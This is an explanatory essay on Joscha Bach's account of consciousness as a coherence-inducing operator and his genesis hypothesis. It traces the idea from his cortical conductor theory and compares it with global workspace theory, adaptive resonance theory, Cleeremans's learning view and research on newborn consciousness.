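# Joscha Bach on consciousness as a coherence-inducing operator and the genesis hypothesis

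## How Bach came to the two claims, and the terms he uses

Joscha Bach, a German cognitive scientist and AI researcher, holds that consciousness is an operator, meaning a rule that takes a system's present state and produces its next one. Here the system is a mind, and the rule changes its contents so that they fit together better. Bach's second claim, the genesis hypothesis, is that consciousness comes early in development, because a complex mind could hardly form without it. A more familiar view is that brains first grow complex and later become conscious.

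Bach has developed these ideas over several years, mostly in conference talks and interviews, and his older texts conflict with the newer ones in at least two places.

Bach came to the subject from cognitive architectures, computer models that try to combine perception, memory, motivation and action in one working mind. He built his own architecture, MicroPsi, to study how emotion and motivation relate to thinking. He researched and taught at the Humboldt University of Berlin, the Institute of Cognitive Science in Osnabrück, the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Program for Evolutionary Dynamics, according to Jim Rutt's podcast interview *EP 334 Worldviews*, and then held research posts at the AI Foundation and Intel Labs. He later founded the California Institute for Machine Consciousness (CIMC), where he is chairman and chief scientist. Rutt tells listeners that he is CIMC's chairman emeritus,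 so the interview is a conversation between colleagues.

### The mind as software

The philosophical position behind these claims is computationalist functionalism, which CIMC's *Foundational White Paper* adopts as the institute's research framework. Functionalism is the view that something is a mind because of what its parts do, much as a pump is a pump whether it is made of steel or muscle. Computationalism is the further view that those parts perform computation, or at least that computation can describe what they do.

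In an interview that Intel recorded in July 2022, Bach defined a machine as any causally stable mechanism that one can describe through state transitions. By this definition, organisms and the universe are machines. People are therefore conscious machines, and the open question is whether anyone can build another. Bach saw no obvious technical reason why not, though he did not think the machines of 2022 were conscious.

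Bach regards software as a regularity, meaning that if matter is arranged in a certain way, anywhere in the universe, a certain pattern will appear in it. A mind is a pattern of that sort in the interaction of many cells. He told Rutt that to be real means to be implemented, so a pattern is real to the degree that it exists in physical things as a cause of behaviour. Money meets this standard well, because a stock market could run on computers with no people involved, so money's causal power does not depend on anybody's belief. The self and consciousness meet it less well. Bach thinks they are partly real and partly a simulacrum, like a box whose label does not match its contents.

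It follows that neurons are never conscious. They are mechanisms that produce something like a dream, or the world inside a computer game, containing objects, colours and an observer who perceives them. Signals from the eyes and skin keep this simulated world consistent with the surroundings. Bach told Intel that consciousness "only exists inside of a dream", and in his account the simulated observer has the experience. Much of Bach's argument depends on this step. If being an observer in a simulation is not enough for feeling something, it is not obvious that making the simulation's contents more coherent would supply what is missing.

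Bach gives separate meanings to three words that people tend to use interchangeably. The mind is the whole body of representations, including the game world. The self is a model of an agent within that world, which he calls the story that the brain tells itself about a person. Consciousness is the awareness that perceiving is happening. In the Intel interview, he divided consciousness into awareness of some content, awareness of how one is attending to that content (for example, as a memory or a hypothetical), and awareness of oneself as the observer.

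Bach cites dreams as evidence that consciousness can exist without a self. A sleeper has no access to sensory data, and the mind wanders through the possibilities of the models it has already built. Some dreams contain scenes and events but nobody in particular to whom they happen, and Bach takes these as consciousness without a self. He says that meditators can reach a similar state while awake, in which a person seems to be something that runs on a brain without being identical to the brain's owner. This evidence has the usual weakness of introspection, since people report a dream without a self after waking, when the self has returned and is doing the remembering. Later in the same interview, Bach also placed consciousness inside the modelled agent, as the part that reflects and directs attention, which is hard to reconcile with dreams that have no such agent.

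Bach distinguishes these terms from "sentience", which he uses to mean a system's knowledge of its environment and its own place in it. He said a corporation could be sentient in this sense and gave the example of Intel, where he worked. Intel might understand its legal, organisational and technical situation through its employees, but nobody experiences being Intel, since the employees only experience being people who work there.

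### The conductor

Before Bach described consciousness as a coherence-inducing operator, he proposed the cortical conductor theory. Closer To Truth's entry *Bach's Cortical Conductor Theory* quotes his paper on the theory at length and dates it to 2019, but the entry links to the proceedings of a 2017 workshop, so the idea is probably somewhat older.

The theory compares the cortex, the brain's outer layer, to an orchestra. The elementary players are cortical columns, which are small vertical groups of cells. During development, reinforcement learning (learning driven by reward) leads the columns to organise themselves into more than fifty larger brain areas, which are the instruments. Most instruments regulate how the organism deals with its environment, whether actual, expected or imagined. The conductor regulates the orchestra by directing attention, resolving conflicts between the players,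 and adjusting their activity and even their rewards. Bach located it mainly in the prefrontal cortex and nearby regions. Like the instruments, it consists of function approximators, which are networks that learn to turn certain inputs into certain outputs, and Bach insisted that it is not a little man in the head.

The conductor also keeps a record of what it has attended to, which Bach calls the protocol. A person can't reflect on or talk about anything missing from the protocol, and it can't become part of a coherent self model. A brain without a conductor could still do most of what brains do, but the person would be a sleepwalker, able to move and perceive with nothing to make these activities coherent.

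Bach concluded from the protocol that a system has phenomenal consciousness, meaning experience as it feels to the one who has it, if and only if it can access the memory of having had an experience. In his view, the experience need not have actually taken place, and what feels like the present moment is the latest entry in the protocol.

In *Phenomenal Experience and the Perceptual Binding State*, a contribution to a March 2019 symposium on conscious AI systems at Stanford, he applied the theory to the "hard problem", the question of why any physical process should come with experience. The paper discusses common intuitions about experience and the first-person perspective, and suggests ways to implement both in a cognitive architecture.

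In the 2019 passages that Closer To Truth quotes, Bach wrote that cortical structures result from reward-driven learning and that the conductor "is trained to regulate the activity of other cortical functionality". On this account, learning produces the conductor along with the other structures. The genesis hypothesis reverses the order and makes the organising process a condition for learning a mind at all, so it is more than the modest extension of the early theory it would be if the conductor were innate. The two accounts could perhaps be reconciled if an infant starts with some crude procedure for making its perceptions agree, and years of practice turn that procedure into the prefrontal conductor. But the 2019 passages don't mention such a procedure, and it seems more likely that Bach changed his mind.

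### From conductor to operator

In the Intel interview of July 2022, Bach described a looser orchestra, in which each of the fifty or so brain areas listens to its neighbours and riffs on what they play. This orchestra can play free jazz without a conductor. He now said that the conductor's purpose is to create coherence. Coherence is the degree to which the representations in a mind agree, meaning that they violate few of the constraints they place on one another. In the 2019 paper, he had only listed coherence, along with reflection, among the things a sleepwalker lacks.

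In 2022 Bach still gave memory a role, but a different one. His example is waking in a poorly lit room. To work out where you are, you try one interpretation of the shapes after another, and you have to remember which ones failed so that you can backtrack. This requires an index of what you have tried, and Bach thinks that keeping such an index gives rise to the stream of consciousness. The 2019 protocol served a similar purpose for reflection and learning, but its use in perception was easier to see in 2022.

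Two months later Bach spoke at the Stanford meeting of the Models of Consciousness conference series. In his abstract, printed in the booklet *Models of Consciousness 2022*, he used the name "virtualism" for the view that consciousness is a simulated property and not a property of physical systems. He described consciousness as a control model of attention, meaning a representation of what the system is attending to, which the system uses to steer that attention. He noted that this account overlaps with several existing theories. These include Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, which holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, and the global workspace theory of Bernard Baars and Stanislas Dehaene, which holds that conscious contents are those that become available to the whole brain. Bach did not use the word "operator" in the abstract or claim there that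 consciousness comes first in development.

Bach named the operator in another talk from the same series, "Consciousness as a coherence-inducing operator". Class Central's course listing for the recording, *Consciousness as a coherence-inducing operator*, gives no year, but the talk was probably given at the next meeting, which AMCS's *Models of Consciousness Conference* (2023) announced for Oxford on 4–8 September 2023. The talk described consciousness as a transition function that acts on a mind's representations and controls how they change over time. This ties the theory more closely to Bach's general view that a machine is anything one can describe through state transitions. On that view, consciousness is one of the rules by which a particular machine gets from each state to the next. Unlike a conductor, which is a part of the brain with a specific anatomical location, an operator is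 something that a brain or a computer might carry out, and it need not have a fixed location in either.

Bach took these themes to a wider public at the Chaos Communication Congress, an annual hacker gathering in Germany. In *Synthetic Sentience*, in December 2023, he started from the success of systems that learn by predicting text and asked whether general intelligence needs consciousness, embodiment and motivation. In *Self Models of Loving Grace*, in December 2024, he turned to the self and returned to the concerns of MicroPsi. He described emotion as what happens within a self model when a motivational system reconfigures it in response to changes in how well the self fits its world. The talks mainly added to his broader account of self and feeling, and neither abstract mentions the operator.

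At the dAGI Summit in 2025, Bach called consciousness a simple coherence-maximizing operator that self-organising agents require, according to the summary in Lifeboat Foundation's *Joscha Bach presents "Machine Consciousness and Beyond"*. The change from "coherence-inducing" to "coherence-maximizing" matters because an operator that maximizes coherence, rather than just bringing some about, has a goal that an engineer can try to write down.

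CIMC has since stated the view more formally in an essay by Bach and Hikari Sorensen, "The Machine Consciousness Hypothesis", and in the white paper. The white paper mainly adds a research programme, which aims to characterise consciousness formally, build it and test it, without judging systems by outward behaviour alone. It also covers the limits of large language models and the ethics of making things whose consciousness is uncertain.

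Bach outlines his recent position most fully in a talk, Lifeboat Foundation's *Joscha Bach delivers "The Machine Consciousness Hypothesis" at Future Day 2026*. He presents the genesis hypothesis separately, describing an algorithm that people are born with and that organises itself to help a mind grow. He still uses the conductor, but it now steps in when dissonance threatens the mind. He also compares how a mind settles on one version of reality to how a blockchain's many copies of a ledger reach agreement.

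The same talk conflicts with the early theory in a second way. Bach now describes consciousness as second-order perception, which means perceiving that one is perceiving, at the same time as the perceiving itself. He says it is a percept rather than a piece of reasoning. In 2019 he held that conscious experience was a memory and that whether it actually occurred did not matter. As late as 2022 he described consciousness as a reflective process that does not work in the same timeframe as perception. The interview with Rutt narrows the gap a little, because Bach grants there that neurons are slow and that perception therefore builds its "now" from prediction and later correction. But a memory that one consults and a percept that happens in the moment are still different mechanisms, and a machine built to have one might well lack the other.

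In Rutt's interview, Bach also treats intelligence as largely independent of consciousness. He considers a Waymo driverless taxi highly intelligent but not conscious. This seems to conflict with the claim that complex minds need consciousness to develop, unless a system can drive a car through a city without having what Bach means by a complex mind.

### The two hypotheses

Bach and Sorensen make one claim about people and another about computers in their essay, and the names for these claims vary. The outline of the 2026 talk presents both as parts of the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis, which is also CIMC's name for its whole framework. Safron, Klimaj and Sheikhbahaee call the first claim the Human Consciousness Hypothesis in a 2026 paper, *Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) and the Human Consciousness Hypothesis (HCH)*, and compare it with Safron's own theory. Separate names are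 better because a reader could accept the first claim and still think that the process needs living tissue.

The Human Consciousness Hypothesis is that human consciousness is a self-organising process with three features. Safron and colleagues list them as genesis (it begins as an early learning algorithm, which complex intelligence requires), coherence (it reduces conflict among mental representations) and second-order perception.

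According to the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis, computers with enough resources could realise the same process through a software layer in which similar self-organisation can take place. The CIMC researcher Stephen Fitz (2025) states the hypothesis more strongly in *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, claiming that consciousness is a functional property of computational systems capable of second-order perception, whatever they are made of.

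## Consciousness as an operator that creates coherence

A brain has no single place where all its information arrives at once. Different areas work in parallel on shapes, sounds, posture, memories and plans, and a signal needs hundreds of milliseconds to cross the cortex, as Bach pointed out in a podcast conversation excerpted in *Joscha Bach on Synthetic Intelligence annotated*. By the time a result from one area reaches another, it is slightly out of date. Yet people experience a single scene in a single present. Bach thinks the brain has to actively create this unity, and that consciousness is the process that creates it.

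### How the operator works

Partial models can't agree or disagree until they share a format. In a 2024 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold, Bach compared the brain to a dark room full of puppies that can only bark at one another. At first no puppy knows what any bark means, but the puppies get fed when their barking is useful, and a common pattern gradually spreads through the room. Bach said that a mind needs a "protocol layer" of this kind, meaning a communication standard (in his conductor theory, "protocol" instead means the record of attended events). The mind also needs a criterion of coherence, on which everything else depends.

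Once models share a format, they can contradict each other. A constraint is a rule about what can be true together, such as that one object can't be in two places or that a cause can't follow its effect. Neighbouring brain areas settle many conflicts by adjusting to each other. In Safron and colleagues' description, the operator directs attention to conflicts that persist. The eyes move to get a better view, memory supplies alternatives, and one of the models changes. Other models then adjust to the change. The mind's new state violates fewer constraints than the last one, and the operator then acts on that state. Bach applies the same account to plans, imaginings and memories, so noticing that two appointments clash would be another example.

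The account explains why people can drive home along a known route with little awareness of driving. The drive produces few conflicts, but a strange noise from the engine gets their attention immediately. The account also fits the small capacity of conscious thought, since a process that handles only what the rest of the brain could not settle does not need to carry much data. In the earlier conversation, Rutt put this capacity at about 50 bits per second. Bach replied that consciousness is less important than people think, and compared it to the United States government, without which the country would keep running for quite some time.

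### An example with numbers

Bach does not appear to have published a formal definition of coherence. CIMC presents consciousness as something "to be formally characterized", so the institute seems to regard this as work in progress. Bach came closest to a definition when he suggested to Hsu that minds may minimise something similar to the energy in energy-based models. These neural networks assign a number, the energy, to each combination of features. The energy is high when features that constrain one another do not match, and the network searches for combinations that lower it.

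The formula and numbers that follow are an illustration of this idea and do not come from Bach. Let c be the degree to which two interpretations conflict, from 0 (no conflict) to 1 (flat contradiction), and let w be a weight for how much the conflict matters. The total violation, V, is the sum over all pairs of interpretations:

V = Σ (w × c)

Suppose a woman wakes in a dim room. She thinks that she is in her bedroom at home, that the grey patch on her left is a window, and that the dark upright shape by the door is a man. But her window at home is on the right, she lives alone, and light from a window should show the man's face, but she can't see it.

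| Conflict | Weight | At first | After she revises the room | After she revises the shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room and window | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Room and man | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Window and man | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total violation, V | | 10 | 3 | 0 |

Her belief about the room is involved in 9 of the 10 points, so her attention goes to that belief. She remembers that she is travelling and concludes that this is a hotel. A hotel window can be on either side, which removes the largest conflict. A stranger by the door is still alarming, but less of a contradiction because hotel staff have keys. The value of c for that pair falls from 1 to 0.5, and V falls to 3. She looks again and sees that the man is a coat on a hook, which brings V to 0.

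The example also shows that a real definition would have to give sensory evidence its own weight, because a coherent interpretation can be wrong. V would still reach 0 if she decided that the grey patch was a mirror and the shape was a coat, and went on believing that she was at home. A mind that represented nothing would also violate no constraints, which would make dreamless sleep the most coherent state. A sensible measure therefore has to reward both how much a mind represents and how well the parts agree. Bach hints at this when he tells Hsu that the experienced present extends as far as people can impose coherence on the world. On that view, a mind does better by bringing more of the world into agreement.

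### Perceiving that one perceives

Someone lying on the grass looking at a cloudless sky has hardly any conflicts to resolve but is plainly conscious. If consciousness were only the repair of conflicts, it should fade at such moments. This is one reason to think that Bach's theory needs a second element, which he calls second-order perception. In one talk he combined the two by describing consciousness introspectively as second-order perception and functionally as an operator on coherence.

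Bach appeals to stability to explain why a single process fits both descriptions. The summary of a talk in Lifeboat Foundation's *Joscha Bach* describes second-order perception as a model of the modeller, which keeps the observer stable inside a self-organising brain. Such a brain has no outside engineer to maintain the observer, so if the process that attends to conflicts drifted or broke down, something within the brain would have to detect the lapse and restore the process. A representation that observing is happening could do that. Another Lifeboat Foundation summary adds that second-order perception stabilises working memory, the small store of things a person is keeping in mind.

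Meditation is an everyday example of a lapse and its repair. Fitz describes sitting down to watch the breath, losing track of it within minutes, and then suddenly noticing. He stresses that the meditator chooses neither the wandering nor the noticing. If he is right, the monitoring runs by itself, as Bach's theory requires. It also need not require a person to do it, and Bach distinguished second-order perception from selfhood in his 2026 conversation with Rutt.

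Second-order perception is also supposed to create the experienced present. The brain receives the sight and sound of a handclap at different times and processes them at different speeds, so the clap has no natural "now" in the brain. On the most plausible reading of Bach, it gets one because the brain represents itself as perceiving the sight and sound together.

Bach insists that all this is perception, not reasoning. Reasoning goes in steps and can happen long after the events it concerns, but a percept has to keep pace with what it tracks, which here is the person's own perceiving as it happens. People don't infer from evidence that they are seeing a red apple. The distinction also affects which creatures could be conscious, because an infant or a cat may be able to perceive its own perceiving without being able to think about it. The idea has philosophical precursors in the "inner sense"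 theories of David Armstrong and William Lycan, who held that a mental state is conscious when the mind perceives it by something like an internal sense.

The argument from stability gives a reason for a brain to monitor its own activity, but Bach needs a further argument that this monitoring must take the rich form of perceiving that one perceives. Many computers contain a watchdog timer, a simple circuit that restarts the machine if a program stops responding. The timer detects and repairs a lapse without perceiving anything.

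### Consensus and resonance

Bach uses two comparisons to explain how agreement could come about in a brain. One is the blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain without a central authority. Messages arrive late, but the computers all follow the same rule for choosing the next entries, so their copies end up with the same history. The parts of a brain could likewise settle on one version of events, and the present can be understood as the latest entry they have agreed on.

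The comparison fails in other respects. Computers on a blockchain hold identical copies, while a brain area that processes sound and one that processes faces hold different contents that only need to be compatible. A blockchain is also designed to make old entries very hard to change, whereas perception constantly revises interpretations it has just formed, as when the man by the door of the hotel room turns out to have been a coat all along.

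The idea of a consensus without a leader is also in some tension with the conductor that Bach still mentions. The outline of his 2026 talk at the Lifeboat Foundation suggests a way to combine them, in which the players would ordinarily reach agreement themselves and the conductor would deal only with failures. Fitz's own version, which is not Bach's, has no conductor. In it, consciousness arises from the communication itself, as many local models exchange imperfect predictions and form a shared model without central control. He proposes to simulate this with a network of small neural models that observe patterns in a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change by simple rules) and report to each other.

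Bach's other comparison is to adaptive resonance theory, which the neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg began to develop in the 1970s. In Grossberg's theory, sensory signals activate a category, such as "man", and the category sends back an expectation of what those signals should be. If the expectation matches the input well enough, the two strengthen each other and settle into a lasting state called resonance. If the match is poor, the network suppresses the category and searches for another. The network changes its long-term memory only during resonance, so a passing mistake does not overwrite what it has learned.

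Unlike the blockchain, Grossberg's resonance gives Bach a worked-out mechanism, in which a mismatch sets off a search and a match stabilises itself. Grossberg also connected resonance to consciousness well before Bach did, arguing that all conscious states are resonant, though not all resonant states are conscious. But Bach seems to use the word more loosely. In the 2026 talk, resonance means that patterns in the mind adjust to match the rhythm of the things they model. Grossberg's resonance is mainly an agreement between levels of the brain, so it could occur when someone looks at a photograph, which has no rhythm.

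### What is new in the theory

The idea that consciousness is a matter of coherence is older than Bach's work. In *The Coherence Definition of Consciousness* (1997), Christoph von der Malsburg asked how the brain creates the unity that people perceive out of the diversity known to be there. He had worked for years on the binding problem, which is how the brain keeps track of which features belong to the same object, and had proposed that neurons signal this by firing in step. He considered the unity of the mind a technical question whose answer would have large philosophical consequences, but admitted that there was still little more than philosophical method for studying it. Bach asks the same question and also treats it as a technical one.

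The two definitions differ mostly in emphasis. Defining consciousness as coherence most naturally describes a state in which the parts of the mind agree, whereas Bach defines it as a process that brings about agreement. A mind that is still sorting out a confusion can meet Bach's definition without meeting the other, which will matter for dreams.

Global workspace theory, in which specialised processes compete to reach the whole brain, is closer to Bach's idea. Ryota Kanai described a version for deep learning in the booklet from OMCAN, the Oxford network that helped organise the 2022 meeting where he and Bach both spoke. Kanai treats the workspace as a shared internal format into which specialist modules translate their results. This is close to what Bach later called a protocol layer.

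Workspace theory best explains access, meaning why a person can talk about, remember and act on the same content. Bach's theory is about agreement among mental contents. His operator exists to remove contradictions, which a workspace could in principle broadcast to the whole brain. The contrast is not sharp, though, because Bernard Baars argued early on that conscious contents have to be consistent with one another. For example, people see an ambiguous drawing of a cube in one orientation or the other, never both at once.

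Coherence, broadcasting and inner perception all have precedents. Bach's contribution is to combine them into one process, describe that process as a rule that takes a mind from one state to the next, and claim that the rule operates very early in life. The combination is more ambitious than its parts, but it can also be wrong in more ways.

### Why a puzzle solver isn't conscious

A sudoku program starts with many candidates for each square and eliminates the ones that conflict until the grid breaks no rules. The physicist John Hopfield's neural networks of the 1980s settle into states of low energy in much the way Bach describes. Both reduce constraint violations, but almost nobody thinks either is conscious.

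Bach can reply that a sudoku program does not perceive itself solving anything. That is true, but it would be easy to add a module that records which square the program is working on and feeds the record back into the search. Few people would think this made the program conscious. To exclude it, Bach has to say more about what a program must perceive to be conscious. He can draw on his wider theory, in which the operator works on a whole simulated world with an observer in it, whereas a sudoku grid contains neither a world nor an observer.

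Safron and colleagues would add further conditions. Safron's theory requires coherence in space, time and causation, within a model that guides a body and gets feedback from it quickly enough to be useful. A system without this grounding could have a working global workspace and still experience nothing. Bach agrees in part. He told Rutt in the earlier conversation that people discover their bodies through a loop of intentions, actions and observations, which a sudoku program lacks. But he treats the loop as information processing, so a simulated body might work as well as a physical one.

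Bach also conceded to Rutt that a machine might never need consciousness of the human kind, because there are "other ways to brute force the same thing". A fast computer could presumably check every pair of representations for conflicts without an attentive observer. If so, a system can become coherent without being conscious, and coherence can't be what makes a system conscious. Bach is better read as saying that consciousness creates coherence in slow, self-organising brains, and that second-order perception distinguishes it from other ways of creating coherence. The puzzle solver isn't a counterexample to that claim. But on this reading, "coherence-inducing operator" no longer defines consciousness, and the account depends mostly on second-order perception, the part of the theory that Bach has specified least.

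### Dreams, psychosis and lowered coherence

Dreams and psychosis pose a difficulty for Bach, who told Hsu that people can only see things that are coherent and experience the rest as noise or chaos. In a dream, a house can turn into a railway station and a dead relative can make breakfast, yet the dreamer is conscious throughout. People with psychosis are also conscious, though they may hold contradictory beliefs or lose track of a sentence halfway through.

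Part of the answer is that these minds are more coherent than they seem. Each moment of a dream usually makes sense as a scene. The contradictions lie between one moment and the next, and once the dreamer has forgotten the house, the railway station conflicts with nothing he remembers. Dreaming also largely shuts out the senses, which impose most of the constraints in waking life. Delusions can even be too coherent, as when a man fits every passing car into one conspiracy. In terms of the example above, he keeps V low by giving almost no weight to evidence against the conspiracy.

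This answer does not cover severe thought disorder, in which the incoherence occurs within the moment, or conflicts that healthy people are aware of but cannot remove. A seasick passenger, for example, feels for hours that the cabin is both still and moving. Bach should use the difference between a state and a process to reply that the passenger is conscious because the operator is at work, whether or not it succeeds. This is a good reply, but it requires him to weaken what he said to Hsu, since the passenger experiences the conflict as something more definite than noise.

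Bach could also reply that the incoherent dream may never have been experienced, but he should probably avoid this reply. He told Hsu that people can remember having been in impossible conscious states, such as a time loop, and that the brain may have made up these memories afterwards. But he had the same suspicion about memories of conscious states in general, and he has since stopped treating consciousness as a memory.

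Another difficulty with treating the operator as a process is that Bach's description of it is too broad. In the talk where he connected second-order perception to the operator, he said that the operator "increases or decreases coherence". Taken literally, this describes almost anything that changes a mind, including a blow to the head, because nearly any change makes a mind more or less coherent.

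On a more charitable reading, the operator controls coherence, lowering it at times in order to raise it later. A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so engineers often let a search accept a worse state for a while in the hope of finding a better one beyond it. People do something similar when they doubt a comfortable belief, or look closely at something they thought they understood and find that it no longer makes sense. The woman in the hotel room has to give up the idea that she is at home before she knows where she is, and for a second or two her picture of the room may be worse than it was.

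That makes psychological sense, but "coherence-maximizing" can then describe only the long run, and Bach has not said how long that is. Without a time limit, a defender could explain away any failure to become more coherent as a temporary sacrifice. A usable definition would have to name a period, perhaps seconds for perception and much longer for beliefs, over which attention to a conflict should leave the mind with fewer violations relative to how much it represents.

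## Does consciousness come before learning or after it?

Bach thinks that consciousness starts around birth, even though a newborn has few models of the world and so has little to make coherent. He thinks these models grow because of consciousness. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's outline of his 2026 talk, consciousness is a pattern that "colonises the mind", and the cognitive architecture that makes people human depends on it.

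### Starting with an observer

Engineers build AI from the outside in, choosing the architecture, the training data and the objective, but a brain has to organise itself from the inside out, with nobody to make those choices. Bach's main argument for putting consciousness before learning is that it might be much easier to grow such a mind from an observer that observes itself observing, and then creates coherence from there, than to design a complete architecture that discovers at the end that it is an observer.

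Bach gives the example of building a machine that behaves like a dog but has no mental states. He thinks the builder would need billions of pieces of dog training data and enormous computing power, because the machine would have to learn the right response to every situation separately. He probably gave this example in his keynote at the AGI-24 conference in Seattle in August 2024, because the keynote's published contents closely match the argument, but he discussed similar ideas in other talks of that period.

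Some arithmetic, which is not Bach's, shows why the number gets so large. If a dog's situation had only 20 features, each either present or absent, there would be about a million possible combinations (2^20). If the right response also depended on the moment before, there would be about a trillion. A machine needs far fewer rules if it has an inner state of hunger and remembers where the food is, since the same hunger explains why the dog begs, raids the bin and comes running at the sound of a tin.

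This is a good argument for giving the machine mental states, but it doesn't show that the machine needs an observer. A program can store a hunger level and a map of the kitchen without perceiving that it perceives anything. Bach's case for the observer rests on coherence. He told Rutt that it seems very hard to hardwire coherent behaviour into a cat, as one would with a robot vacuum cleaner, and "much easier to evolve a cat" that becomes coherent the way he does.

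The cat example is about evolution, though, and the genesis hypothesis is about infants. Evolution might have favoured conscious cats because consciousness is useful to adult hunters, even if it appeared late in each kitten's development.

Bach's remarks on babies in the 2022 interview with Intel come closer to what he needs. A hungry baby has reflexes to seek, to suck whatever is in its mouth, and to swallow liquid. Together they get it fed, and the pleasure of a full stomach teaches it to look for milk. Without the reflexes, there would be too many possible behaviours to try. In the genesis hypothesis, consciousness plays a similar role on a much larger scale. However, Bach says the feeding reflexes disappear once the baby has learned to feed. Consciousness stays, so it must also do something for minds that have finished growing.

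### From a first consciousness to a person

In Bach's account, infant development has six steps. First, a "primordial consciousness" appears in a mind without contents, an event he compares to the Big Bang. This consciousness then separates a world model, which tracks physical things, from a sphere of ideas, which tracks abstract ones. The infant learns to reason about a flat plane at roughly the age when it crawls, and then about three-dimensional space when it walks. It fills this space with objects, plants and animals and learns their names. The personal self develops last, between the ages of about two and a half and five.

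He reads the opening of the Book of Genesis as a description of the same sequence. The spirit moving over dark waters stands for consciousness before it has any contents. Heaven is the sphere of ideas, earth is the world model, and the land and living creatures are what the infant learns to perceive. The humans God creates in his own image stand for the personal self, a model of a person that consciousness comes to mistake for itself.

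The biblical reading is very weak evidence. Adults remember almost nothing from before the age of three, so the ancient writers are very unlikely to have been describing their own infancy. A story that goes from formlessness to people in six days also fits many other processes that start simple and become complicated.

Psychologists can test the developmental steps, and the spatial ones look doubtful if they are about perception. At three to five months, well before they crawl, infants typically begin to see depth by comparing the images from their two eyes. The late arrival of the self is more plausible. Most children recognise themselves in a mirror by age two, but recognising one's own face requires less than having a story about who one is. Bach used a similar order in 2023, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Joscha Bach*, where his seven stages of life start with "reactive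 survival" in the infant and reach the personal self only in the young child.

### What "prerequisite" could mean

Bach mixes three claims about consciousness and learning: that consciousness comes first in time, that complex minds cannot develop without it, and that it makes their development easier. Crawling illustrates the difference. Most babies crawl before they walk, but some walk without ever crawling, so crawling usually comes first but isn't necessary. It might also make walking easier to learn, but that is a separate claim.

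According to the Lifeboat Foundation's summary of Bach's 2025 talk, consciousness emerges early "as a prerequisite for learning", which is a claim about both timing and necessity. Safron and colleagues limit the claim of necessity to complex intelligence. The dog and cat arguments support only the claim that learning is much easier with an observer, since it could still be possible without one.

Bach can't consistently hold that all learning needs consciousness. In his account of the brain, cells learn from rewards to exchange useful signals before there is any coherent observer. He also takes seriously the universality hypothesis, which says that different architectures that learn the same task tend to develop similar internal structures. He has concluded that if engineers trained a network for long enough on everything a person perceives and does, the person would wake up in it. The observer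 would then be the last thing the network learned. This would be an inefficient way to make a conscious mind, but it would show that not all learning needs consciousness.

In July 2022 Bach told Intel that one can be conscious "without the ability to learn", as long as working memory keeps updating. Henry Molaison came close to this after brain surgery in 1953. He could hold a conversation and learn some motor skills, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new events. Bach's remark is consistent with the three claims, which concern what learning requires rather than what consciousness requires. It is harder to reconcile with his later suggestion to Rutt, made "for the sake of the argument", that consciousness is a particular kind of learning algorithm. To hold both views, he would have to count settling on an interpretation of the present moment as learning, even when it leaves no lasting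 trace.

### Learning to be conscious

The Belgian psychologist Axel Cleeremans puts learning first. He argued in *The Radical Plasticity Thesis* (2011), and with colleagues in *Learning to Be Conscious* (2020), that consciousness is something the brain learns to do. Much of the brain's activity happens without awareness, just as a camera responds to light without being aware of it. The brain becomes conscious by continually and unconsciously redescribing its own activity to itself, until it has a theory of its own states and of what they mean for it.

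Cleeremans and his colleagues have built small neural networks to show how this might work. One network learns a task, such as recognising digits. A second network receives the first one's internal states and learns to bet on whether the first one's answer is right. It has no built-in information about what those states mean, so it has to learn which of them go with correct answers. Cleeremans adds that a conscious system must care about its states, and that people learn about themselves partly by acting on the world and dealing with other people.

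Children often seem to develop in this order, acquiring a skill before explicit knowledge of it. In a 1970s experiment, Annette Karmiloff-Smith and Bärbel Inhelder asked children to balance blocks on a narrow support, including some with a hidden weight at one end. Children of about four did well by feel. Children of about six often did worse, because they had formed the theory that things balance in the middle and ignored what they felt. Older children succeeded again and could take the weight into account.

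Cleeremans can also explain why awareness seems to grow with practice, as when a wine taster comes to notice flavours that once ran together. His account also doesn't have to say what a newborn's observer would observe before the infant has learned to perceive much, which is an awkward question for Bach. But a network that bets on another network's answers doesn't obviously feel anything, and the four-year-olds who could not explain how they balanced the blocks were surely conscious while doing it. The experiment shows that children learn to recognize what they know, but it doesn't show that they learn to have experiences.

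Safron and colleagues try to reconcile the two sides by suggesting that early consciousness needs at most a very minimal self, simple enough to act as an inductive bias (a built-in preference for some ways of modelling the world over others). Conscious access could then develop gradually through learning, as Cleeremans describes. This is probably the best compromise, but it gives Bach less than he wants, because second-order perception looks more like something Cleeremans would expect a child to learn.

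Even within Bach's institute, people disagree about the order. Fitz proposes that self-models emerge from systems that are already learning, which is closer to Cleeremans's view. Bach himself suspects that consciousness is almost binary. In his conversation with Rutt, he compared it to a combustion engine that stutters and then runs steadily. If he is right, consciousness should begin fairly sharply, whereas on Cleeremans's account an infant should become conscious gradually.

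### A kind of learning that marks consciousness

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, in *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), connect learning and consciousness without saying that either comes first. They propose a rich form of learning, "unlimited associative learning", as the marker of which animals are conscious. An animal with this ability can learn about new combinations of features, such as a particular colour with a particular smell, as well as single features. It can also connect events separated by a gap in time, build new associations on old ones, and change its behaviour when something it valued loses its value.

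Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that an animal could do all this only if it had the capacities that most researchers associate with minimal consciousness, including selective attention, a unified view of the world and the ability to distinguish itself from its surroundings. They think these capacities evolved together, probably during the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago. They also think that most vertebrates, some arthropods and some molluscs, such as octopuses, have them.

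This gives Bach some support, since it ties consciousness to flexible learning rather than to language or reflection. But the argument treats such learning as evidence of consciousness, which doesn't show that consciousness makes learning possible. Ginsburg and Jablonka also allow that an animal might be conscious without showing this kind of learning, so an infant that fails their tests could still be conscious.

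### Newborns and fetuses

The claim about timing is the easiest to study. In *Can We Detect Consciousness in Newborn Infants?* (2024), the philosopher Claudia Passos-Ferreira reviewed four markers that researchers associate with consciousness in adults. Three are evidence that newborns are conscious and one is evidence against it. She concluded that newborns are probably conscious. That is reasonable, but scientists validated such markers on adults who could describe their experiences. An infant's brain might produce the same signals for other reasons, or be conscious without producing them.

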